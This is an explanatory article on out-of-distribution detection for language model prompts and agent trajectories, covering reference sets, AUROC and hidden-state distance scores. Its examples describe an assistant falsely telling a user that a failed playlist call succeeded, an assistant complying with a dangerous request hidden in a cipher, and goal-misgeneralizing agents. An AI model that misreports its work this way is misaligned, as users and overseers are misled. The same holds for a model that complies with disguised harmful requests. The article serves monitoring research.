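# Out-of-distribution detection for language model prompts and agent trajectories

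## What out-of-distribution detection asks

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a model's training data, or from another set of examples its developers chose for comparison. Models tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training data and less predictably on others. A detector gives each input an OOD score, which is higher the less the input resembles the comparison data. When the score is high enough, the surrounding system can block the input, pass it to a person or have the model ask for help.

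A prompt or trajectory is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data it is compared with, called the reference set. The term has no meaning until someone specifies that set. For example, a question in Swahili is out-of-distribution for a set of English conversations but ordinary for the logs of a Kenyan help desk.

### A failed tool call

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows what a detector is for. An assistant has one tool, a function that creates music playlists. The user asks for a gym playlist named "Gym Beats" and lists three songs. The assistant calls the function, which returns an error. The assistant then congratulates the user on the new playlist, even though it does not exist.

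In the training data that Feng and colleagues describe, function calls always succeed and the conversations are labelled "safe". A guard model, a separate model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe, can learn from this data that all function calls are safe, and it will then label the playlist conversation safe. An OOD detector doesn't need examples of deception. It may flag the conversation simply because an error message appears where the reference set has only successes.

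Current detectors rarely manage this. In one of the benchmark's main tests, a guard model alone caught 0.6% of the conversations in this category, which also covers assistants that pretend to have tools they lack. Adding a detector based on distances between the model's internal vectors raised this to 2.7%.

### Unfamiliar, harmful or wrong

An alarm on the playlist conversation would be correct in three ways: the situation was new, the reply misled the user, and the model handled the task badly. An OOD score measures only novelty, and many inputs have some of these properties but not others.

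The benchmark of Feng and colleagues includes 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili, among them a knock-knock joke about a banana and an orange. The joke is an example of benign novelty because it is harmless but very different from the text in an English reference set.

Harmful conversations can also be in-distribution. The guard model's training data contains both safe and unsafe conversations, and one of the test sets contains more unsafe conversations from the same source. In one of them, a user asks which countries have less intelligent people, and the assistant names several after some caveats. This conversation is in-distribution if the reference set is the whole training set, but might be out-of-distribution if a developer used only the safe conversations as the reference.

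Detecting out-of-distribution inputs is also different from predicting whether the model will make a mistake. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats these as two related problems. One of the paper's classifiers, which labeled film reviews as positive or negative, got 11.9% of held-out reviews wrong even though they came from the same collection as its training data.

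Models often answer unfamiliar input correctly. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) added single-character typos to 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for the open model Llama 3.1 8B, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Novelty is therefore some evidence of error, but a system that refused every question with a typo would refuse many that the model would have answered correctly.

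### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The ten invented conversations and scores below illustrate the usual measures. Suppose a developer's reference set consists of logged English conversations in which every tool call succeeded, including a few with bad advice that nobody removed.

| No. | Conversation | Like the reference set? | Harmful? | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Playlist call succeeds; assistant confirms it | Yes | No | 1.2 |
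| 2 | Reminder call succeeds; assistant confirms it | Yes | No | 1.5 |
| 3 | Weather call succeeds; assistant reports the forecast | Yes | No | 2.0 |
| 4 | Recipe search succeeds; assistant adds unsafe storage advice of a kind already in the logs | Yes | Yes | 2.4 |
| 5 | Currency call succeeds; assistant gives the rate | Yes | No | 2.9 |
| 6 | Playlist call fails; assistant reports the failure | No | No | 5.8 |
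| 7 | Playlist call fails; assistant claims success | No | Yes | 6.1 |
| 8 | Assistant invents the result of a tool it does not have | No | Yes | 7.0 |
| 9 | User asks for a joke in Swahili and gets one | No | No | 8.3 |
| 10 | User hides a dangerous request in a cipher; assistant complies | No | Yes | 8.9 |

The detector flags every input that scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 6.0, it flags conversations 7 to 10. Recall is the share of cases needing a flag that get one. If the aim is to catch harm, recall here is three of the four harmful conversations, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the detector flags, here one of six, or 17%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 removes the false positive but cuts recall to 25%. Lowering it to 2.2 catches all the harmful conversations but also flags half of the acceptable ones.

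AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret AUROC more simply as the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The table has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation. The harmful one scores higher in 19 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.79.

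If "positive" instead means unlike the reference set, the same scores give an AUROC of 1.0, because all five unfamiliar conversations score above all five familiar ones. The same detector therefore detects novelty perfectly but harm only moderately well, and readers can learn little from a published AUROC until they know which cases the researchers counted as positive.

The choice of negative cases matters too. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of safe, in-distribution conversations score above it, and then measure recall on each harmful test set. In the table, this convention would leave only conversations 1, 2, 3 and 5 as negatives. The false positive rate at a threshold of 6.0 would drop from 17% to zero, because the Swahili joke no longer counts. (Feng and colleagues report false alarms on Swahili separately.)

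Hendrycks and Gimpel also caution that AUROC is not ideal when positives and negatives differ greatly in number. Monitoring data is often this imbalanced. A false positive rate of 1% on a million acceptable conversations means 10,000 false alarms, while the same traffic may contain a few dozen harmful conversations.

### Hidden states and trajectories

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

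The model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Each layer revises a token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that Suresh and colleagues study, has 32 layers, so a 500-token conversation produces 16,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

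Detectors have to condense this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) averages the final-layer vectors over all the tokens of a text, which leaves one vector per text to compare with the reference set. Other detectors use the token probabilities, on the theory that a model predicts unfamiliar text poorly. In practice, access limits the choice. Suresh and colleagues could read the hidden states of Llama, but OpenAI's interface did not expose the internals of its models.

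An agent is a language model that acts through tools over several steps. A tool call is text, a series of tokens in which the model names a function and its arguments. Outside software runs the function and returns the result as more tokens for the model to read. A trajectory is the full step-by-step record of the task, reasoning, actions and observations. "Gym Beats" is a short trajectory with one action and one observation.

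Longer trajectories raise problems that a single prompt does not. The novelty may be a short error message among thousands of routine tokens, or an unusual order of ordinary steps. Each step also becomes part of the input to the next, so one strange observation can affect the rest of the run.

### From fixed classes to open text

Statisticians have studied anomalies and outliers for decades, but the neural network version of the problem is much newer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the name "out-of-distribution detection". They worked with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of classes and give each class a probability. They scored each input using only the largest of these probabilities, and took a lower value as stronger evidence that the input was out-of-distribution.

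This method worked well in many tests. It achieved an AUROC of 0.95 in distinguishing photographs of everyday objects, which the classifier was trained on, from photographs of scenes. It achieved only 0.61 in distinguishing newspaper text from weblogs, using a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text. The probabilities were also misleading when read literally. A classifier of handwritten digits, given random noise, assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average.

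The fixed list of classes made it fairly clear what counted as unfamiliar. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) contains 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or checking a balance, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that fitted none of them ("how are my sports teams doing"). The best system still recognised only 66% of the out-of-scope queries, while the strongest classifier sorted about 96% of the in-scope queries correctly.

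Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that more engineering will not close such gaps. A classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an airplane, and may label an airplane "dog" with high confidence. A photograph from the training collection can also produce an uncertain label if it shows several objects. Label uncertainty and distance between hidden states are therefore both indirect and fallible measures of novelty. In one of their tests, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced much the same internal features for dogs as for cats, and a distance-based detector identified the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54, barely above chance. Most of their experiments use images, but the objection applies to any detector built on a model's features, because it can only use distinctions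 that the model has learned to represent.

A generative language model has no fixed list of classes. Its only "classes" are the possible next tokens, and a low probability for the next token may just mean that several continuations are equally good. Ren and colleagues point to two further difficulties, that the output can be any text and that an error in one token affects those that follow. Their summarisation model, trained on BBC articles, sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

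That model's training set was narrow enough that CNN articles clearly lay outside it. Suresh and colleagues note that truly out-of-distribution data is hard to define for models with massive pre-training. They therefore began with a small model trained only on clean, simple stories, so any typo was certain to be new to it.

### Goal misgeneralization

In a new situation, a model may remain competent but pursue the wrong goal, which is a worse failure than a garbled summary. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding what it does. The paper's best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training,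 the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They formally define it as occurring when the agent earns low reward in the new environment and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of policies that pursue no goal. The goal attributed to the agent is the one that best explains its behaviour. In CoinRun, "go right" explains the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin".

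*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds the condition that the model must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little tuning or prompting would get it to do the task. A model need not represent or "desire" a goal for the definition to apply. In one of the paper's examples, Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten worked dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model output "What's 6?" Its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

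In both examples, a proxy (the end of the level, the habit of asking) matched the intended goal throughout training, so rewards, demonstrations and tests on more data of the same kind could not distinguish the proxy from the goal. The difference appears only on an input unlike the training data, which is why a warning of unfamiliar input would be useful. An alarm on the first level where the coin is not in its usual place would alert the agent when "go right" stops being a safe substitute for "get the coin", and the agent could stop or ask for help.

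The separation is not always this clear. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent that learned to find cheese in a maze still used the corner as a proxy even when training placed the cheese at varying points near that corner, so the training data already contained some evidence against the proxy. More varied training can also remove the problem before any detector is needed. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour.

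The argument for a warning also assumes that the score responds to the change that matters. Moving the coin alters a small part of the picture, and a detector may respond more strongly to an unusual background that is irrelevant to the goal. Gopher's case is harder because 6 + 2 differs from the ten worked dialogues in having no unknowns, but is very familiar arithmetic relative to the text that Gopher learned from.

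## Deciding what counts as in-distribution

Most prompts to a language model are familiar relative to some data and new relative to other data. An image classifier usually has one training set, which makes a natural reference set. A language model is trained in several rounds on very different data, and *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) argues that the meaning of "in-distribution" should therefore be reconsidered. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the definition to the application, so whoever builds the detector has to choose one.

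### Four candidate reference sets

The reference set could be the pretraining data, a large collection of text from which the model learns to predict the next token. It could also be the post-training data, the example conversations and ratings used to shape how the model responds. Other options are conversations that reviewers have judged safe and the recent traffic of a single deployment.

| Reference set | Who can read it | What a flag means | How it goes stale |
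|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The developer, and outsiders if the developer publishes it | The input is unlike almost anything the model has read | New events, names and slang appear after the cut-off date |
| Post-training data | The developer, and anyone who fine-tunes the model on their own data | Training gave the model no example of how to respond to such input | Each new version of the model brings new data |
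| Curated safe conversations | Whoever compiled them | Nobody has reviewed and approved anything similar | Products, tools and policies change but the collection does not |
| Recent traffic | The company that runs the deployment, within its privacy rules | Users of this product have not been sending such input | Habits shift within weeks, and unnoticed abuse becomes part of the set |

The choice often depends on which data is available. A bank that uses an outside developer's model can read its own logs and reviewed conversations, but seldom the model's training data. It may have to use a public dataset instead, as Ren and colleagues did when they needed text from every domain and chose C4, a large collection of English web pages.

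Feng and colleagues argue for using post-training data to define what is in-distribution when the aim is to catch misbehaviour. Pretraining data may describe almost any failure, but they think a model learns which behaviour is acceptable mostly from post-training. They therefore count a failure as OOD if it is absent from their restricted post-training data. Their distance and perplexity detectors use only the safe conversations in that data as their reference set.

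### One message, four verdicts

Suppose a customer writes in Swahili to a bank's English-language assistant, pastes in a letter and asks for a summary.

The message is in-distribution relative to a multilingual pretraining corpus, because the web contains plenty of Swahili and plenty of letters. If the bank uses C4 as a substitute for that corpus, the message counts as out-of-distribution, because C4 is in English. The post-training data probably includes many requests for summaries, but perhaps few or none in Swahili. Whether the message is in-distribution relative to that data depends on how many there are, which only the developer can check.

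Relative to a curated set of safe English conversations, the message is OOD. Feng and colleagues tested how often detectors flag harmless Swahili conversations. Their guard model alone flagged none. Adding a perplexity score raised the share to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance instead (the distance from the reference set's average, scaled by how much the set varies in each direction) raised it to 98.4%. When they added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference set, the share fell to 7.6% with no loss of recall on the harmful test sets. This suggests that a reference set can be repaired with few examples. However, the benchmark has no set of harmful conversations in Swahili, so it doesn't show whether the repair also lets harmful Swahili messages through.

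If in-distribution means similar to recent traffic, whether a detector flags a message depends on when its logs were collected. If the bank opens to Kenyan customers in March, a detector built on February's logs will flag the Swahili message. By June, when one message in twenty is in Swahili, a detector built on May's logs may pass it, although neither the message nor the model has changed. If fraudsters were also active that spring, the newer detector may pass their messages too.

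None of these verdicts determines whether the assistant should reply. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* also offers a definition based on inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and one of these conditions can hold without the other. For example, the model may summarise Swahili letters well, but the bank may prefer to decline them because none of its staff can check the summaries.

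### Background shift and semantic shift

The message differs from the bank's usual traffic in its language, and perhaps also in what it asks for. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, separate these two kinds of change. They divide the features of a text into background features *b* and semantic features *s*, according to how each relates to the correct label *y*:

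p(*b* | *y*) = p(*b*), but p(*s* | *y*) ≠ p(*s*)

The label gives no information about the background features *b* but some about the semantic features *s*. A background shift is mainly a change in *b*. For example, book reviews say "book" where film reviews say "movie", but "best" and "beautifully" signal praise in both. A semantic shift is mainly a change in *s*, as when a system for booking flights receives a request for meal vouchers. Other papers call background shift "covariate", "domain" or "non-semantic" shift.

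A chat assistant has no labels, so the definition needs a substitute. The closest is the kind of response the input calls for. A shift is semantic if it changes what kind of response would be right, and background otherwise. By this test, the switch to Swahili is a background shift. The request for a summary is a semantic shift if the bank's customers have only asked about balances and cards.

Some shifts are hard to classify as background or semantic. Suppose a familiar question about a balance arrives as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. If a person sent it and an ordinary sentence will do as a reply, only the background has changed. But if it came from a program that can only read JSON, the correct response to the same input has changed too. The failed playlist call is a semantic shift, even though it changes far less of the text than a typical background shift would.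 Most of the conversation is familiar, but one short error message means that the assistant should report a failure instead of a success.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the two shifts often occur together, and they classify each dataset by the more prominent one. Their choices are debatable. For example, they count film reviews that people minimally edited to reverse the verdict as a semantic shift, although the training data contains both praise and criticism.

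Datasets can also differ in ways that make a test too easy. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses two collections of film reviews as an example of background shift. Reviews average 19 tokens in one collection and 230 in the other, so a detector could do well by measuring length alone.

### Near and far

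Researchers also describe inputs as near or far OOD, but they define distance differently. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark mainly of images, near inputs have only a semantic shift, while far inputs also have an obvious domain shift. Pictures of clothing count as near to handwritten digits because they share a visual style. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023) calls an input near if it has either kind of shift. Ren and colleagues classify inputs by document type. For their BBC-trained summarisation model, news from other publishers is near, and forum posts and dialogues are far. A CNN article on a familiar topic is therefore near OOD for Ren and colleagues, but it fits neither *OpenOOD* category because only its source has changed.

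A dataset's origin can also be a poor guide to how far it is from the training data. Ren and colleagues treated legal documents as OOD for a translation model, but none of the nine scores they tried distinguished them from in-distribution text, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51. The legal documents shared more of their individual words with the training data than any other test set did. Naming the change ("same requests, new language") is usually clearer than calling it near or far.

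### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

The objection that Li and colleagues raise against detectors built on a supervised model's features or uncertainty applies even with a well-defined reference set. Premise by premise, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An OOD detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution.
2. A model trained only to tell familiar classes apart has no reason to learn features that would set other inputs apart.
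3. Even if it does learn such features, which ones matter depends on the new inputs, and nobody has those in advance.
4. Uncertainty about an input's label is different from uncertainty about where the input came from.
5. Detectors that look for unusual features or uncertain labels therefore answer a different question, and better scoring formulas cannot remove all of the resulting errors.

To test the claim about missing features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from new ones using a model's features. Real detectors don't have the new images to train on. Even with this advantage and features from the largest model they tried, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set of new images. They call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have separated some of the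 remaining cases.

This premise is weaker for generative language models. To predict the next token in all kinds of text, a model has to represent language, topic and format. Chen and colleagues' results support this, though they used RoBERTa, a smaller model that analyses text instead of generating it. Mahalanobis distances on its pretrained features detected background shifts with an average AUROC of 0.93. After fine-tuning on classification tasks, this average fell to 0.72, while detection of semantic shifts improved from 0.74 to 0.89. In one of the tasks, the features gradually lost information about sentence length and word order during fine-tuning.

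The problem can therefore return when developers fine-tune a language model for a narrow job. Feng and colleagues found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line in their guard model's hidden states, running from safe to unsafe. Adding the distance score helped least with harmful conversations that fell along the same line. But the guard model's hidden states still worked better than those of the original pretrained model, so broader features are not always more useful.

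When Li and colleagues used the new images themselves to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that suited one set of new images made detection worse on others. It is just as hard to know which features will matter for a language model, because a developer can't tell from a bank's English conversations whether the next unfamiliar input will involve a new language, a cipher or a failed tool call.

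The evidence on label uncertainty is strong for images but weaker for language. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through, and on average 66.5% of the new images also passed. For language, they tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. About 95% of sentence pairs based on image captions passed, but those pairs pose the same task with the same labels, so the model may have been confident because it was right. A similar classifier in Arora and colleagues' tests lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on the caption pairs. Li and colleagues' second test set, based on questions about Wikipedia, is better evidence because it poses a different task. The paper's table lists pass rates of 83% to 88% for this set, but its text gives a figure above 92%.

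A language model can also estimate the probability of the whole input, p(*x*), which requires no labels. Li and colleagues object that p(*x*) is still the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(*x* | OOD) / p(*x*), and p(*x*) is only the denominator.

They show that a more accurate model of the reference set can be a worse detector, using an example where the input is a single number. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and new values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values gives low probability to extremes on both sides, and its AUROC as a detector is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks larger values as stranger, and its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible result.

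### The best reply

Zhang and colleagues supply the missing half of the ratio. They fine-tune a language model on the reference set and compare it with the original pretrained model, which stands in for the distribution of everything else:

S(*x*) = p_pretrained(*x*) / p_fine-tuned(*x*)

The score is high when fine-tuning has made the text relatively less likely. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a ratio of this form is the best possible test if both probabilities are correct. One comparison used newsgroup posts as the reference set and short film reviews as the new input. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 had an AUROC of 1.000 with the ratio. With the fine-tuned model's likelihood alone, the AUROC was 0.008, because shorter texts have higher likelihoods whatever their content.

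The ratio is based on the assumption that new inputs are ordinary human language. On spam text messages, many with deliberate misspellings, it scored only 0.87, while the likelihood alone scored 0.96. A request written in cipher would violate the same assumption.

Supervised features can also do better than one might expect from Li and colleagues' argument. On Larson and colleagues' 150-intent dataset, Zhang and colleagues' best ratio score had an AUROC of 0.92, while a distance method that used the intent labels reached 0.98. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the large number of classes helped. Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally improves detection, and that what counts as OOD is ultimately up to the user. Their argument is convincing against a universal detector, but weaker against one that looks for specified kinds of change from a specified reference set,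 provided that the model's features reflect those changes.

### Writing down a reference set

A team can settle most of these questions before it computes any scores:

1. Decide what a flag will do. At the bank, it might send the message to a member of staff.
2. Name the data, including its source, dates, filters and version, and say whether one example is a message or a whole conversation. The bank might choose all conversations from April to June that a reviewer approved.
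3. List the changes that should raise the score and those that should not. The bank might want flags for new kinds of request and failed tool calls, but not for Swahili or long letters.
4. Have two people judge borderline cases separately before either sees a score. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes an image benchmark that kept only the images that both annotators called OOD. This makes the test cleaner but removes the unclear cases, so keep a record of the disagreements.
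5. Check that supposedly new test cases are absent from the reference set. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the model's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91.
6. Set a date for the next review, and name the person who will approve additions and remove examples that no longer belong.

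## Measuring distance in hidden states

A common way to score a new input against a reference set is to turn each text into a single vector of hidden states and measure how far the input's vector is from the reference vectors. This requires access to a model's internals, although the same steps work on vectors from a separate text-embedding model. No examples of unfamiliar input are needed.

### Mahalanobis distance

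The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run every text in the reference set through the model and save the hidden states at one layer.
2. Reduce the token vectors of each text to one vector, for example by averaging them.
3. Compute the mean **μ** of these vectors and their covariance matrix **Σ**, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
4. Run the new input through the model and reduce it to a vector **z** in the same way.
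5. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of **z** from the mean:

MD(**z**) = (**z** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**)

Strictly speaking, this is the squared distance, but taking the square root would not change which inputs rank as more unusual.

Suppose the vectors have two coordinates. The reference set has mean (0, 0), and its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The point (4, 0) is two standard deviations from the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 4²/4 = 4. The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations away, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

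This scaling can matter a lot. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) compared several distances on requests to dialogue systems, including Larson and colleagues' dataset of 150 intents. Euclidean distance did far worse than every version of Mahalanobis distance. After fine-tuning on the intents, the vectors of familiar requests varied mostly along about 150 directions. Out-of-scope requests stood out in the other directions, where familiar requests hardly varied, and Euclidean distance gives these small deviations no extra weight.

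With fine-tuned RoBERTa, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.984 on the 150-intent dataset. The detector still accepted some out-of-distribution requests that closely resembled a known intent. For example, it accepted "read my friend's text message" because the dataset has an intent for sending text messages.

### Subtracting a background distance

A text can be far from the reference mean for reasons that have little to do with the reference set. Some directions in a model's hidden states vary widely across all kinds of text, so an extreme value there is weak evidence that an input is new to this particular set. Ren and colleagues correct for this by fitting a second Gaussian, with its own mean and covariance, to a broad background collection. They then subtract the distance to the background:

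RMD(**z**) = MD(**z**) − MD₀(**z**)

This is the relative Mahalanobis distance. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the background also has mean (0, 0) but a variance of 4 in both directions.

| Point | Distance to reference set | Distance to background | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| (12, 0) | 36 | 36 | 0 |

The reference set and the background of general text vary equally in the first direction, so the subtraction removes that direction from the score. In the second direction, the reference set varies much less than the background, so most of the distance remains.

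In the last row, the point (12, 0) is six standard deviations from both means, yet its relative score is zero. An input far from both means, such as a request in cipher, could therefore get a low relative score. A team that wants to detect such inputs should keep the plain distance as well.

The relative score is closely related to the ratio that Zhang and colleagues use. If both Gaussians are accurate, the score equals twice the logarithm of the background probability divided by the reference probability, plus a constant. Ren and colleagues read a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as out-of-distribution, but because of the constant, zero is not a reliable dividing line. For example, the score at (4, 0) is zero, even though the probability density there is four times as high under the reference Gaussian as under the background Gaussian.

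### Early results on summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues tested both scores in 2022 on their BBC-trained summarisation model. They fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 BBC examples and another to 10,000 texts from C4. The model's encoder reads the article and its decoder writes the summary, so they could average and score the input and output vectors separately. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separates the new texts from held-out BBC examples.

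| New texts | Input, plain | Input, relative | Output, plain | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reddit stories | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Forum threads | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Casual chats | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The subtraction helped most with other news articles, which resemble BBC articles. Scoring the summary also helped. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the human-written summaries to which they fitted the output Gaussian.

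The results for English-to-French translation were weaker. The plain distance on inputs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.90, and the relative distance raised most of these to between 0.80 and 0.97. The exception was the legal documents that none of the paper's scores could detect, where the relative distance lowered the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.39. Using sentences from C4 as the background gave results very similar to using ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages.

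Both models did one job and had a well-defined training set, which are favourable conditions for a distance score.

### Choosing tokens and a layer

Averaging gives every token equal weight. A five-token error message makes up only 1% of the average for a 500-token conversation, although the vectors of later tokens may also contain some information about it. Averaging can also cancel differences completely. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between the averages can separate the two groups.

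The main alternative is to use only the last token's vector. In models such as Llama, each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector can reflect the whole text. But the model uses this vector to predict what comes next, so it may reflect how a text ends more than what it contains. A prompt that ends with a closing bracket could look unusual among prompts that end with question marks, even if they all contain the same request. Ending every text with the same short template would remove this particular difference.

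Choosing a layer involves a similar compromise. Ren and colleagues use the final layer, whose vectors the model converts directly into next-token probabilities. A difference that barely affects those probabilities may be easier to find in an earlier layer. The best layer for one kind of shift may also do poorly on another, the same difficulty Li and colleagues had with choosing features. A team that compares layers on known shifts should therefore hold back some kinds of shift for a final test.

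### Estimating the covariance

The vectors of Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 coordinates, so their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 4,096 reference texts or fewer, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula cannot be used. With somewhat more, the inverse exists, but the smallest variances tend to come out too low, which inflates the distances. In the two-dimensional example, estimating the second variance as 0.05 instead of 0.25 would raise the score of (0, 2) from 16 to 80.

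New texts from the reference distribution get inflated scores in the same way. Suppose a team estimates the covariance of 4,096-coordinate vectors from 10,000 texts, and the vectors follow a Gaussian. Those 10,000 texts will have an average score of about 4,096, while new texts from the same source will average about 6,900. A threshold based on the original texts would therefore flag most ordinary inputs, so the team needs a separate set of familiar texts to choose the threshold.

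A standard remedy is to add a constant to every variance. Adding 0.25 in the example cuts the score of (0, 2) from 16 to 8 and barely changes the score of (4, 0). This makes the scores more stable, but also less sensitive in the directions where the reference set varies least.

Another remedy is to discard the low-variance directions, but Podolskiy and colleagues found the signal in those directions in their fine-tuned model. When they discarded the highest-variance directions instead, the score performed about as well as the full distance and was more stable across different amounts of training data. The directions that contribute most to a Mahalanobis score can thus be the hardest to estimate, and a single unusual feature may still go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary ones.

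### Reference sets with several clusters

A single mean describes a reference set well only if the vectors form one cluster. Suppose half of a bank's conversations concern balances and lie near (−5, 0), while the other half concern lost cards and lie near (5, 0). The mean is (0, 0), where there are no conversations. An unfamiliar request that lands there gets a score of zero, the lowest possible.

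In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) plotted the encoder vectors of translation models in two dimensions and saw several clusters, although the Mahalanobis distance assumes one. In their tests, the distance had an AUROC of 0.92 for changes of language, such as Catalan sentences given to a model trained on Spanish, 0.78 for changes of subject, such as medical text, and 0.84 for unfamiliar kinds of dialogue. The plots don't show how many of the detector's errors are caused by the assumption of a single cluster.

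Darrin and colleagues propose an alternative that uses next-token probabilities instead of hidden states. For each reference text, they average the model's probabilities over all the tokens it generates. They do the same for a new input, and its score is the difference between its average and that of the most similar reference text. This requires no assumption about clusters. The best version had AUROCs of 0.88 for language, 0.86 for subject and 0.86 for dialogue. It did better than Mahalanobis distance on subject and dialogue but worse on language.

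Both methods performed poorly on BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that follows instructions. Its developers did not choose German as a training language, so Darrin and colleagues tested whether the detectors could tell German sentences from sentences in the model's training languages. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and their own method scored 0.71.

If the reference texts have class labels, a detector can compute one mean per class and use the distance to the nearest. This is the standard version in Podolskiy and colleagues' comparison, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, but a single mean for all 150 intents did about as well. Their analysis of the vectors suggests that this is because the familiar requests, although they formed many clusters, occupied relatively few directions, and the out-of-scope requests differed in the remaining ones. Using a single mean for several clusters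 is a serious problem when new inputs fall between them, but less of one when new inputs differ in a direction that none of the clusters uses.

### Nearest neighbours and cosine similarity

A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new vector to its closest reference vector, or to the *k*-th closest, so it needs neither a single mean nor a covariance matrix. It correctly gives a high score to an input that lies between two clusters. The drawbacks are that the detector has to store and search the reference vectors, and that the ordinary version weights every direction equally.

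Neither Mahalanobis distance nor nearest neighbours is consistently better. Hofmann and colleagues compared them on the BBC summarisation model, using averaged token vectors and four collections of new texts. Mahalanobis distance had the higher average AUROC on inputs (0.88 against 0.80), while nearest neighbours had the higher average on outputs (0.88 against 0.86).

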